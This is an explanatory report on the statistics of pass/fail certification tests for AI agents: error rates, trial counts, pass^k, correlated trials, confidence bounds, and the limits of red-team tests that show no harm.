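# Pass/fail certification of AI agents: how often small tests certify the wrong agent, and what correlated trials do to the error rates

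## What a pass/fail gate for an AI agent certifies

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as querying a database, filling in a web form, editing a file or writing to a customer. A company that wants an agent to book flights or issue refunds without supervision will normally test it first. The simplest test has a fixed number of attempts and a pass mark. For example, the agent might make ten attempts and receive a certificate if at least nine succeed.

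Luck plays a large part in the result of such a short test. If the attempts also tend to succeed or fail together, ten of them may provide much less information than ten independent attempts would. A tester can calculate both effects, but only after defining what the certificate certifies.

### Why the same agent passes and fails the same task

A conventional program normally does the same thing each time it is given the same input, but an agent often does not. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs on a desktop computer. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%. On the other 42% or so, it passed some runs and failed others with the same instruction.

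The obvious suspect is the way language models write. A model picks each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a list of likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the picks are. At temperature zero the model always takes the likeliest candidate. That ought to make an agent repeatable, and it doesn't. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it, and found low consistency of outcomes for all of them. Part of the cause lies in the machinery. Computers round sums slightly differently depending on the order of the additions, and that order can shift with the number of other requests a server is handling. (Reasoning models offer no temperature setting, so for those models ordinary sampling was still at work too.)

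Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three smaller open models at temperature zero and also used software that makes a model's output independent of the server's other traffic. A model that passed a task once still did not reliably pass it again. One of the three, OpenCUA, had an average success rate of 0.259, but its chance of passing a task in all three attempts was only 0.180.

Other causes lie in the task and its environment. An instruction may have two sensible readings, only one of which the grader accepts. Rewriting the OSWorld instructions to spell out the success criteria raised the GPT-5 agent's chance of passing three out of three attempts from 0.454 to 0.576. Cosmetic changes to the desktop that were irrelevant to the task lowered the same chance for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.612 to 0.557. Agents also plan the same task differently from one attempt to the next, and some plans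 are more reliable than others.

It hardly matters to the tester which of these applies. A certification test of ten attempts is a sample from a range of possible behaviour, and another ten attempts would quite likely give a different count.

### The gate and its two errors

A *task* is one distinct problem given to the agent, such as one booking request. A *trial* is one attempt by the agent at one task, which a *grader* (a program, a model or a person) marks as passed or failed. If the grader produces a score, someone also has to choose the passing score. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, counts a trial as passed if it scores at least 0.75. Raising the passing score to 0.90 changes the ranking of agents, and the new ranking has a correlation of 0.74 with the original.

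A *gate* is a test with a fixed number of trials and a *pass mark*, the minimum number of trials an agent must pass to be certified. All the calculations here use a gate with ten trials and a pass mark of nine.

The count of passes is evidence about the agent's *true success rate*, its long-run share of passed trials over the tasks the certificate covers. Buyers want to know this rate, but nobody observes it directly. The issuer sets a *required success rate*, here 0.90, that an agent must have to deserve the certificate. This requirement is different from the nine passes out of ten, which also come to 0.90, because an agent can score nine out of ten with a true success rate well below or well above the requirement.

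The gate's *false-pass rate* is the probability that an agent below the required success rate passes, and its *false-fail rate* is the probability that an agent at or above the required rate fails. Both depend on the agent's true success rate, and if the trials are independent, both follow from the binomial formula. An agent with a true success rate of 0.70 passes the 9-of-10 gate 14.9% of the time, and one at 0.80, which is also below the requirement, passes 37.6% of the time. An agent at 0.95 fails the gate 8.6% of the time, and one at exactly 0.90, which still meets the requirement, fails 26.4% of the time.

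Reporting only one of the two errors is useless. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which deals with gates that check an agent's finished work, explains why with two extreme cases. A gate that rejects everything never certifies broken work, and one that accepts everything never rejects sound work, so either would look perfect if only the error it avoids were reported.

Published gates often omit the information needed to calculate either error rate. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that approves an agent for deployment at a pass rate of 0.95 or more, sends it to a human reviewer between 0.80 and 0.95, and blocks it below 0.80. These thresholds apply to the observed pass rate, so the error rates depend on the number of trials. With ten independent trials, an agent would have to pass all ten to be approved, and one with a true success rate of exactly 0.95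 would be approved only 60% of the time.

### Four claims

The true success rate is defined "over the tasks the certificate covers", so designing any gate starts with choosing those tasks. This choice comes before the number of trials because the same nine passes can be good evidence for a claim about one set of tasks and poor evidence for a claim about another.

The narrowest claim covers only a fixed list of tasks chosen by the tester. Software developers make this kind of claim when they check that a new version of an agent still handles a known case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running the agent 10 to 50 times on one fixed task and requiring a minimum success rate, such as 80% for a task that should succeed 90% of the time. Running more trials can make this claim as precise as the tester wants.

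But buyers mostly want a claim about the *population of tasks* from which the tested ones came, such as all the booking requests that customers will send next month. The tested tasks then matter only as a sample, so the tester has to define the population and draw from it. Few benchmarks do this. For *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks by hand and revised each instruction until only one outcome counted as correct. This makes grading fast and objective, but the tasks are not a random sample of what customers ask for, so we can only assume that a success rate on them holds for real customers. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that even if we knew an agent's success rates on the tested tasks exactly, we would still be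 uncertain about the tasks nobody tested, and no number of attempts would correct an unrepresentative mix.

A claim about the average over tasks lets strong results on some tasks make up for failures on others. That may be reasonable when all failures are about equally serious and someone will catch them, but such a claim is a poor guarantee for a customer whose request is of a kind the agent nearly always gets wrong.

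A claim about *every task* gives that customer some protection, but the tester then needs a separate gate for each task, and each gate adds another chance of a false fail. An agent with a true success rate of 0.95 on each of ten tasks is comfortably above the requirement. It passes any one 9-of-10 gate 91.4% of the time, but it passes all ten gates only 41% of the time.

An issuer has to choose between listed tasks and a population, and also between the average and every task. For a booking agent the complete wordings would run like this:

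| | On average | On every task |
|---|---|---|
| These exact tasks | Over these ten requests, the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time. Repeated trials of the ten can establish this. | On each of these ten requests, the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time. This takes enough trials of each one. |
| A population of tasks | Over the requests customers send, the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time. This takes many different requests, drawn at random. | On each request a customer might send, the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time. |

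No sample of tasks can establish that an agent meets the standard on every request if the population is too large to test in full. A tester can show at most that the requests on which it falls short are rare.

### One average, two very different tasks

Milletarì and Kundu of Microsoft organise agent tests into three levels. A *scenario* is a set of tools together with the starting state of the environment, such as a retailer's order system. An *instance* is a specific task within a scenario, and a *sample* is one attempt at an instance. In this report, instances are called tasks and samples are called trials. Test results are usually averaged first over the trials of each task and then over the tasks, and each step discards information about the level below.

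They show how much can get lost with a population of just two tasks. The first turns up with probability 0.75, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.2. The second turns up with probability 0.25, and there the agent succeeds with probability 0.8. The average success rate is

$$0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.35.$$

This agent succeeds one time in five on the common request and four times in five on the rare one, so no customer experiences its average success rate of 0.35. An agent that succeeded 35% of the time on both requests would have the same average but would be a different product, because customers couldn't mostly rely on it for either request.

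The average also depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. Swapping the two weights, so that the easier request becomes the common one, raises the average to 0.65 without any change in the agent. A certificate for an average therefore has to specify the mix, and it goes out of date when the mix of customer requests changes.

### Passing every time: pass^k

Many users care more about consistency than about average performance. A refund agent that handles a certain kind of request correctly today should also do so tomorrow. In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all $k$ independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can identify a successful attempt,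 but in customer service the customer gets the first attempt.

For a single task with true success rate $p$, pass^k is simply $p^k$. To estimate it, a tester runs the task $n$ times, counts $c$ passes, and computes

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ stands for the average over tasks. The fraction has a plain meaning. Out of all the ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ recorded trials, it is the share in which every picked trial is a pass. With nine passes in ten trials and $k = 2$ there are 45 possible pairs, 36 of which avoid the failed trial, so the estimate is 0.80. For $k = 8$ it is 9 out of 45, or 0.20.

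Raising the observed pass rate to the power $k$ gives an estimate that is too high on average. For the same nine passes and $k = 8$, it gives $0.9^8 = 0.43$, more than twice the previous figure. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this method amounts to drawing trials with replacement, so it can count one recorded pass several times as if each were a new attempt.

In the first τ-bench results, OpenAI's gpt-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, succeeded on about 61% of trials in the retail part, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If the agent had had the same success rate of 0.61 on every task, pass^8 would have been $0.61^8$, or about 2%. The actual figure is far higher because the agent passed some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Likewise, in the two-task population, pass^2 is $0.75 \times 0.2^2 + 0.25 \times 0.8^2 = 0.19$, while squaring the average success rate gives 0.1225.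 A tester therefore has to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results.

Pass^k is strict, but it is an average over tasks and does not show how reliable the agent is on each one. A pass^8 of 25% could come from an agent that always succeeds on a quarter of the tasks and always fails on the rest, or from an agent that succeeds about 84% of the time on every task. Distinguishing the two requires the results for each task.

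The measure is still in use. Claw-Eval reports the share of tasks an agent passes on every trial, which is the same estimator with $k$ equal to $n$. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a successor of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate. The ratio is 1 if the agent either always or never solves each task, and it falls as success becomes less repeatable.

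### Independent for one claim, correlated for another

Suppose a tester picks one booking request from the two-task population and runs the agent on it ten times, resetting the environment after each trial. Whether the ten trials are independent depends on the claim the tester wants to certify.

If the certificate covers only one request, repeated trials of that request are independent. The agent has a fixed success rate on it, either 0.2 or 0.8, and a pass on the third trial doesn't change the chance of a pass on the fourth. The tester doesn't know which rate applies and runs the trials to find out.

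If the certificate is about the population, the same ten trials are correlated. The chance of a pass on the first trial is 0.35. If the agent passes, the probability that the request is the easier one rises from 0.25 to 0.57, and the chance of a pass on the second trial rises to 0.54. If the agent fails the first trial, the chance of a pass on the second is 0.25. The probability of two passes in a row is 0.19, compared with 0.1225 for two independent trials with the same average pass rate, and the correlation between the two outcomes is about 0.30.

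Milletarì and Kundu attribute the correlation between trials to the draw of the task. All ten trials share the drawn task's success rate, so an easy task makes every trial more likely to succeed, even though the trials don't physically influence one another. The correlation would be zero if every task had the same success rate, and it grows as the rates differ more between tasks.

An agent with an average success rate of 0.35 should not pass a 9-of-10 gate. If each trial uses a freshly drawn request, it passes about once in 1,850 tests. If all ten trials use the same drawn request, it passes 9.4% of the time, almost always because the easier request was drawn. Ten fresh requests give ten independent trials for the population claim, so the plain binomial calculation is correct for that claim. They provide very little evidence about any one request, since each is tried only once.

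### Who issues certificates for agents

Several kinds of organisation already vouch for AI systems or have proposed to, but most vouch for something other than a success rate.

The largest American developers have accepted outside audits, at least on paper. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The agreement provides for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's internal controls on its models are working. In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they set no date for the auditors to finish. Because an audit of controls assesses how a company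 runs its safety work, a company could do well in one even if its agent fails a third of its booking requests.

AIUC-1, a standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, comes closer to certifying the agent itself. According to Schellman, an audit firm that assesses companies against the standard, the agent first goes through adversarial tests for faults such as invented facts, leaked data and unsafe use of tools, and auditors then decide whether the evidence conforms to the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adds that the adversarial tests are repeated every quarter. Here too, the final decision is about conformity with a standard, not a success rate over a stated population of tasks.

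Companies can also run their own gates before deployment. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum thresholds for consistency and safety that an agent would have to meet before moving from pilot to production, and they compare this to certifying aircraft systems.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for a certificate specific to agents. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from lowest to highest: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An *autonomy certificate* would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A third party, possibly a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would issue it. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer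 would check the argument with private tests. A certificate would hold only for one set of technical specifications in one environment. The developer would have to renew it if the agent got a new tool or moved to a new environment, though perhaps through a shorter process if the change is small.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through rounds of tests with a user. In the first round, the user gives no help. If the agent reaches a threshold T, a minimum accuracy or completion rate, on all the main tasks, it counts as fully autonomous. If not, the user helps a little more in each further round until the agent reaches T. In the terms defined above, a pass is a claim about every task on a fixed list, the kind of claim for which false fails accumulate fastest. Feng and colleagues don't specify T or the number of trials.

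## Choosing the number of trials and the pass mark when trials are independent

Feng and colleagues left open the two numbers that turn a test into a gate, the number of trials and the threshold. A tester who has to fill them in can work out beforehand what each choice would lead to. The binomial formula is enough if the trials are independent for the claim in question. (When trials succeed and fail together, the figures below no longer hold.)

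### The operating characteristic curve

Take a gate with $n$ trials and a pass mark of $m$, and an agent with a true success rate of $p$. The agent passes the gate with probability

$$P(p) = \sum_{x=m}^{n} \binom{n}{x} p^x (1-p)^{n-x}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $x$ passes, and the sum runs over every count that meets the pass mark. For the 9-of-10 gate, the sum has two terms. The first, $10p^9(1-p)$, is the probability of one failure, which can occur on any of the ten trials, and the second, $p^{10}$, is the probability of none. At $p = 0.70$ the terms are 0.121 and 0.028, for a total of 0.149.

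The *operating characteristic curve* of a gate plots the probability that an agent passes against the agent's true success rate. Below the required 0.90, the height of the curve is the false-pass rate. At 0.90 or above, the distance between the curve and 100% is the false-fail rate.

| True success rate | Chance of passing 9 of 10 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.1% | 1.1% false pass |
| 0.60 | 4.6% | 4.6% false pass |
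| 0.70 | 14.9% | 14.9% false pass |
| 0.80 | 37.6% | 37.6% false pass |
| 0.85 | 54.4% | 54.4% false pass |
| 0.90 | 73.6% | 26.4% false fail |
| 0.95 | 91.4% | 8.6% false fail |
| 0.99 | 99.6% | 0.4% false fail |

The gate reliably stops an agent that fails half the time, and it rarely stops an excellent one. It does badly on agents in between. For example, an agent with a success rate of 0.85 makes 50% more mistakes than the requirement allows, but is more likely to pass the gate than be stopped.

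The curve is continuous, so an agent just short of the requirement has almost the same chance of passing as one that just meets it. The chance is 73.2% at a success rate of 0.899 and 73.6% at 0.90. The worst false-pass rate and the worst false-fail rate of any gate therefore always add up to 100%. More trials make the curve steeper around the requirement but don't change this sum, so a tester can't keep both errors small at every success rate. Testers usually name two rates some distance apart, one clearly inadequate and one clearly good, and limit the error at each.

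### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

Telephone manufacturers solved this problem a century ago. Parts arrived in large lots and testing every part was expensive, so they had to decide from a sample whether to accept each lot. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) used probability theory to design samples that minimized the cost of inspection. By the time Dodge and Romig (1941) published *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, the Bell System was using printed tables of plans, each with a sample size and an allowed number of defects.

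Their *consumer's risk* is the probability of accepting a lot with the highest share of defects the buyer will tolerate. The *producer's risk* is the probability of not accepting a lot of the factory's usual quality. These correspond to a false-pass rate and a false-fail rate, each at one stated level of quality.

One of their examples has a lot of 1,000 pieces, a tolerance of 3% defective, and a consumer's risk of 10%. A plan that allows no defects needs a sample of 75 pieces, while one that allows two needs 170. The 75-piece plan rejects 28.7% of lots with the factory's usual 0.45% of defects, and inspectors then have to check every remaining piece in those lots. Including that work, it requires an average of 340 inspections per lot, compared with 205 for the 170-piece plan. Wrongly failing an agent also creates extra work, since engineers may spend days looking for a fault that isn't there.

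Dodge and Romig also assumed a random sample and an inspection that never misses a defect. Neither assumption is safe for agents. But agents fit the binomial formula better than telephone parts do in one respect. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, has to assume a very large lot to use the formula, because removing a piece changes the proportion of defects among those left. An agent can make any number of attempts, so testing one doesn't require this assumption.

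### From two stated risks to a gate

Suppose the issuer wants an agent at 0.80 to pass at most 5% of the time and an agent at 0.95 to fail at most 10% of the time. With $c$ as the number of failures allowed, the gate has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{c}\binom{n}{d}(0.20)^d(0.80)^{n-d} \le 0.05, \qquad \sum_{d=0}^{c}\binom{n}{d}(0.05)^d(0.95)^{n-d} \ge 0.90.$$

NIST writes these as equations and notes that they have no direct solution. A short search finds the smallest gate. The search starts with no failures allowed, finds the fewest trials that satisfy the first condition, and checks the second. If the second is not met, the search allows one more failure and repeats both steps.

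| Failures allowed | Fewest trials | Pass mark | False-pass rate at 0.80 | False-fail rate at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 4.4% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 22 | 21 | 4.8% | 30.2% |
| 2 | 30 | 28 | 4.4% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 37 | 34 | 4.5% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 44 | 40 | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 4.8% | 3.8% |

The inadequate agent passes about equally often in every row. The rows differ in how often the good agent fails, and the first row to meet both limits has 44 trials and allows at most four failures. With three failures allowed, the false-fail rate is already too high at 37 trials, and adding trials without allowing another failure would raise it further.

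The pass mark of 40 in 44 is 90.9%, close to nine in ten. The false-pass rate for an agent with a true success rate of 0.80 falls from 37.6% to 4.4%, almost entirely because there are more trials.

The design controls the errors at 0.80 and at 0.95, but not between them. An agent at 0.85 is below the requirement, so this gate is correct to fail it 81% of the time and wrong to pass it the other 19%. An agent at exactly 0.90 deserves the certificate but fails 45% of the time. The 10% limit on false fails holds only for agents at 0.95 or above. Between 0.90 and 0.95 the false-fail rate is higher, which the issuer has accepted in exchange for a shorter test.

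An issuer who finds 19% too high can move the inadequate rate closer to the requirement. The next table varies only the inadequate rate, keeping the two risks at 5% and 10% and the good agent's rate at 0.95.

| Inadequate rate | Gap to 0.95 | Smallest gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 17 of 19 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 40 of 44 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 70 of 76 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 223 of 239 |

Only the last gate keeps the false-pass rate at or below 5% for every agent below the requirement, and it takes 239 trials. Halving the gap here takes a little over three times as many trials. The random error in a measured pass rate shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, which alone would make the factor about four, but measured pass rates also vary less as the true rate approaches 1.

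Tightening the error limits adds fewer trials than narrowing the gap between the two rates. Cutting the false-pass rate at 0.80 from 5% to 1% raises the smallest gate from 44 trials to 62, while narrowing the gap from 0.15 to 0.10 raises it from 44 to 76. The 9-of-10 gate is too small even for its own rates, 0.70 and 0.95, since it would need nine more trials to bring the false-pass rate at 0.70 under 5%.

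Small gaps cause the same trouble when comparing several options to find the best. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for an agent to recover from a failed step. When the success rates differed by 0.40, 128 runs of each option were enough to certify the better one 97.9% of the time. When they differed by 0.06, 512 runs of each were enough less than 0.1% of the time. The paper used a looser bound than the exact binomial, which makes the second figure lower than it has to be, but a gap that small takes many runs to detect under any method.

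### Gates that allow no failures

The simplest gate requires the agent to pass every trial. An agent with a true success rate of $R$ does so with probability $R^n$. To keep this at or below 5%, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R},$$

rounded up to a whole number.

| Rate to rule out, $R$ | Clean trials needed | Chance that an agent at 0.99 passes | Failure rate at which an agent passes 90% of the time |
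|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 74.7% | 1 in 276 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 55.3% | 1 in 560 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 5.0% | 1 in 2,838 |

An all-pass gate needs fewer trials than any other gate to give the same protection. Requiring 14 clean trials guards against certifying an agent at 0.80 as well as the 44-trial gate does. But it also makes it harder for good agents to pass. An agent at 0.95, comfortably above the requirement of 0.90, gets through 29 clean trials only 22.6% of the time. The last column shows how much better than the requirement an agent has to be before it can expect to pass. An all-pass gate makes sense where a single failure would be enough for the issuer to refuse the certificate, for instance because the failure is a payment to the wrong person. For ordinary mistakes, it mostly rejects agents that deserved to pass.

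The same formula gives the highest failure rate $\varepsilon$ still compatible, at 95% confidence, with $n$ clean trials. This rate satisfies $(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05$, so for ten clean trials it is 25.9%. An agent that fails a quarter of its trials would produce ten clean ones in a row more than one time in twenty, so the tester can't yet exclude it.

For small failure rates, $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is close to $-\varepsilon$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so the upper limit is about $3/n$. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might report its risk as zero, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. The rule gives 30% for ten trials, where the exact limit is 25.9%, and 3% for 100 trials, where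 the exact limit is 2.95%.

### Failures too rare for a clean test to exclude

The number of clean trials needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate being tested for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to red-team tests, in which testers give a model prompts designed to make it produce something harmful. A harmful output counts as a failure, so a developer that reports none has in effect passed an all-pass gate. Kaur calls it a *false certification* when a model with an unacceptable harm rate produces no harmful outputs in the test.

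A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of completing the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark without causing harm, and a 59.4% chance of doing so on the 520 prompts of AdvBench. On the largest of the eight suites Kaur examined, which has 2,100 prompts, the chance is 12.2%. Bringing it below 5% would take 2,995 prompts. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have that many. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against harms that occur once in 100 prompts but weak evidence against those that occur once in 1,000. It puts a ceiling of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the harm rate, and Kaur recommends publishing that number instead of stating only that no harm occurred.

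These figures assume independent prompts and apply only to prompts like those in the benchmark. They are calculated from the size of the test and an assumed harm rate. Kaur did not measure how often the models produce harm.

Kaur also derives a limit beyond which larger benchmarks stop helping. The argument compares two hypotheses, a harm rate of $p$ and a harm rate half as large. A clean result on $n$ prompts multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

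$$\left[\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right]^n \approx e^{-np/2}.$$

Halving the odds requires $n$ to be at least about $1.39/p$. If nobody can afford more than 100,000 independent trials, even a perfect result can't halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. The 100,000 is an assumed budget, and cheaper trials would lower the limit in proportion. The limit is probably higher for agents, since a trial that involves logging in, searching and paying costs far more than one prompt. Ruling out a booking agent that charges the wrong customer once in 10,000 bookings would take 29,956 trials without a failure at the 5% level.

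How far the odds must fall depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, the odds must fall by a factor of 100. By Kaur's calculation, this takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. Similarly, the 5% and 10% used above are conventions, and an issuer who knows that a false pass does far more harm than a false fail has good reason to choose other numbers.

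Kaur's second route is to use a test that provokes the failure, instead of running more trials. In Kaur's made-up example, a determined attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. At those rates, one failed attack would carry as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The tester has to know both rates, which requires a model known to be unsafe to practise on. The whole attack also counts as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to the ones before.

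### Exact and approximate bounds

A gate gives only a pass/fail verdict. A buyer who also wants to estimate the agent's true success rate can use the number of passes to calculate a confidence bound on it.

The *Clopper–Pearson bound* is calculated from the binomial formula. If an agent passes nine of ten trials, the tester finds the true success rate at which it would pass nine or more exactly 5% of the time, which is 0.606. At any lower rate, the probability of nine or more passes would be below 5%, so 0.606 is the 95% lower bound. Nine passes in ten trials is therefore consistent with an agent that fails almost four times in ten. For 40 passes in 44 trials, the lower bound is just over 0.80, as expected for a gate designed to reject an agent with a true success rate of 0.80.

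A certificate that depends on this bound is equivalent to a gate. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that the upper bound on the error rate is at or below the limit exactly when an agent with an error rate at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of doing at least that well. The tester can therefore work out the pass mark in advance and skip the bound.

Most evaluators who report any uncertainty use a different formula, the normal approximation, which takes the observed pass rate $\hat p$ and adds and subtracts a margin:

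$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

For nine passes in ten, the normal-approximation 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 1.09, although a success rate can't exceed 1. For ten passes in ten, the margin of error is zero, so the formula implies that the agent never fails.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. They drew each true accuracy at random between 0 and 1 and counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. These figures are averages over all accuracies, and the approximation is worst near the top of the range, where certification takes place. For an agent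 with a true pass rate of 0.90 and ten trials, the interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time, mainly because the agent passes all ten trials 35% of the time, and the interval then has zero width.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called the coverage of the normal interval "chaotic" and found that the usual textbook advice on when it is safe to use is misleading. For small samples they recommended either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which calculates its margin of error from the candidate success rate instead of the observed one. Bowyer and colleagues give much the same advice. Both groups consider the Clopper–Pearson interval a poorer choice because it tends to be wider than necessary.

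Wilson intervals are sensible for reporting a benchmark score, but the exact bound is still the better choice for a gate. Wilson intervals achieve their stated coverage on average but fall below it at some success rates. The advantage of the exact interval, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), is that its coverage can't drop below the stated level. The difference shows up in small gates that require every trial to pass. Under a one-sided Wilson bound, 25 clean trials are enough to certify a success rate of 0.90, but an agent at exactly 0.90 produces 25 clean trials 7.2% of the time. An issuer who has promised to certify such an agent at most 5% of the time needs 29 clean trials, as given by the exact calculation.

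Some frameworks allow a third verdict, inconclusive, when there is too little evidence to pass or fail an agent. *AgentAssay* (2026) tests new versions of agents with a Wilson interval. With a threshold of 0.85, 45 passes in 50 trials are inconclusive, but 180 in 200, also 90%, count as a pass.

### Whether a good agent can get its certificate

Making a certificate nearly impossible to earn is an easy way to make it trustworthy. Priye and colleagues call the chance that a deserving candidate gets its certificate *availability*, and they argue that this is often harder to secure than trustworthiness. They study models that answer only when their confidence seems high enough and otherwise hand the case to a person. Their main example is a certificate that at most 10% of the model's answers are wrong.

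Availability is one minus the false-fail rate, and it takes two steps to calculate. First find the largest number of errors $e^*$ that still satisfies the certificate's limit. Then compute the probability that a candidate with true error rate $r$ makes no more than that many:

$$\text{availability} = \sum_{d=0}^{e^*}\binom{n}{d} r^d (1-r)^{n-d}.$$

A candidate with a true error rate of 5%, half the permitted level, needs 179 trials for an 80% chance of earning the certificate. This is consistent with the last row of the gap table, where the same pair of rates required 239 trials for a 90% chance.

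Even a perfect agent can't show in ten trials that its success rate is at least 0.90, because the lower bound after ten passes is 0.741. The certificate first becomes possible at 29 trials, and an agent with a true success rate of 0.95 then earns it 22.6% of the time. Adding trials can lower that chance. Between 30 and 45 trials the agent must still pass every one, so its chance falls to 9.9% at 45. At 46 trials the pass mark can allow one failure, and the chance rises to 32.3%. A tester with a budget for 45 trials should therefore run 29 or, if the budget can be extended, 46.

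Availability falls steeply as the candidate's true rate approaches the limit. Priye and colleagues show this for a system that needs a separate certificate for each of 50 groups of cases. Keeping the chance of any wrong certificate at 5% requires a stricter standard for each group, which raises the number of trials needed for 80% availability from 179 to 450 per group. That increase is fairly mild, and even 500 groups would need only 600 trials each. But if the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, 50 groups need 13,407 trials each instead of 450. Even a single gate would need more than 5,000 trials to give an agent with a true success rate of 0.91 an 80% chance of proving that its rate is above 0.90.

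A developer whose agent only just meets the requirement therefore has little to gain from a longer test, and improving the agent will normally be cheaper. An issuer who wants to certify each kind of request separately has to budget for the total across all kinds. Even an agent that makes only half the permitted errors needs 450 trials per kind, or 22,500 trials for 50 kinds.

### Pass marks in use or proposed

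The table applies the binomial formula to pass marks that others have recommended, with the 9-of-10 gate and the 44-trial design for comparison.

| Gate | Agent at 0.80 | Agent at 0.90 | Agent at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 67.8% | 93.0% | 98.8% |
| 40 of 50 | 58.4% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 29 of 30 | 1.1% | 18.4% | 55.4% |
| 10 of 10 | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% |
| 9 of 10 | 37.6% | 73.6% | 91.4% |
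| 40 of 44 | 4.4% | 54.7% | 93.3% |

The first two rows show the 80% threshold from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* at the shortest and longest tests it recommends. The guide sets the threshold below the expected 90% to allow for bad luck, and an agent with a 90% success rate rarely fails. But an agent with an 80% success rate passes more often than not, and running 50 trials hardly helps because the threshold equals that agent's success rate. The test is reasonable for warning developers that a new version has become much worse, but a pass would be very weak evidence that the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

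For safety-critical tasks, the same guide requires success on every run. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9% after ten runs without a failure, and 5.8% after fifty. Both seem high for a safety-critical task. The strictness of the rule depends mostly on the number of runs, even though it allows no failures.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, published in June 2026, errs in the other direction, by often rejecting agents that meet its standard. The test suites in its pilot study had 30 scenarios each, so its 95% threshold for approval requires 29 passes. That protects well against approving an agent with a true pass rate of 0.80, but an agent at 0.95 gets approval only 55.4% of the time. A longer test would not help that agent much, because when the threshold equals the agent's true rate, the chance of passing tends towards one half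 as the number of trials grows. A developer who wants to be reasonably sure of approval with 30 scenarios needs an agent at about 0.98, which passes 87.9% of the time.

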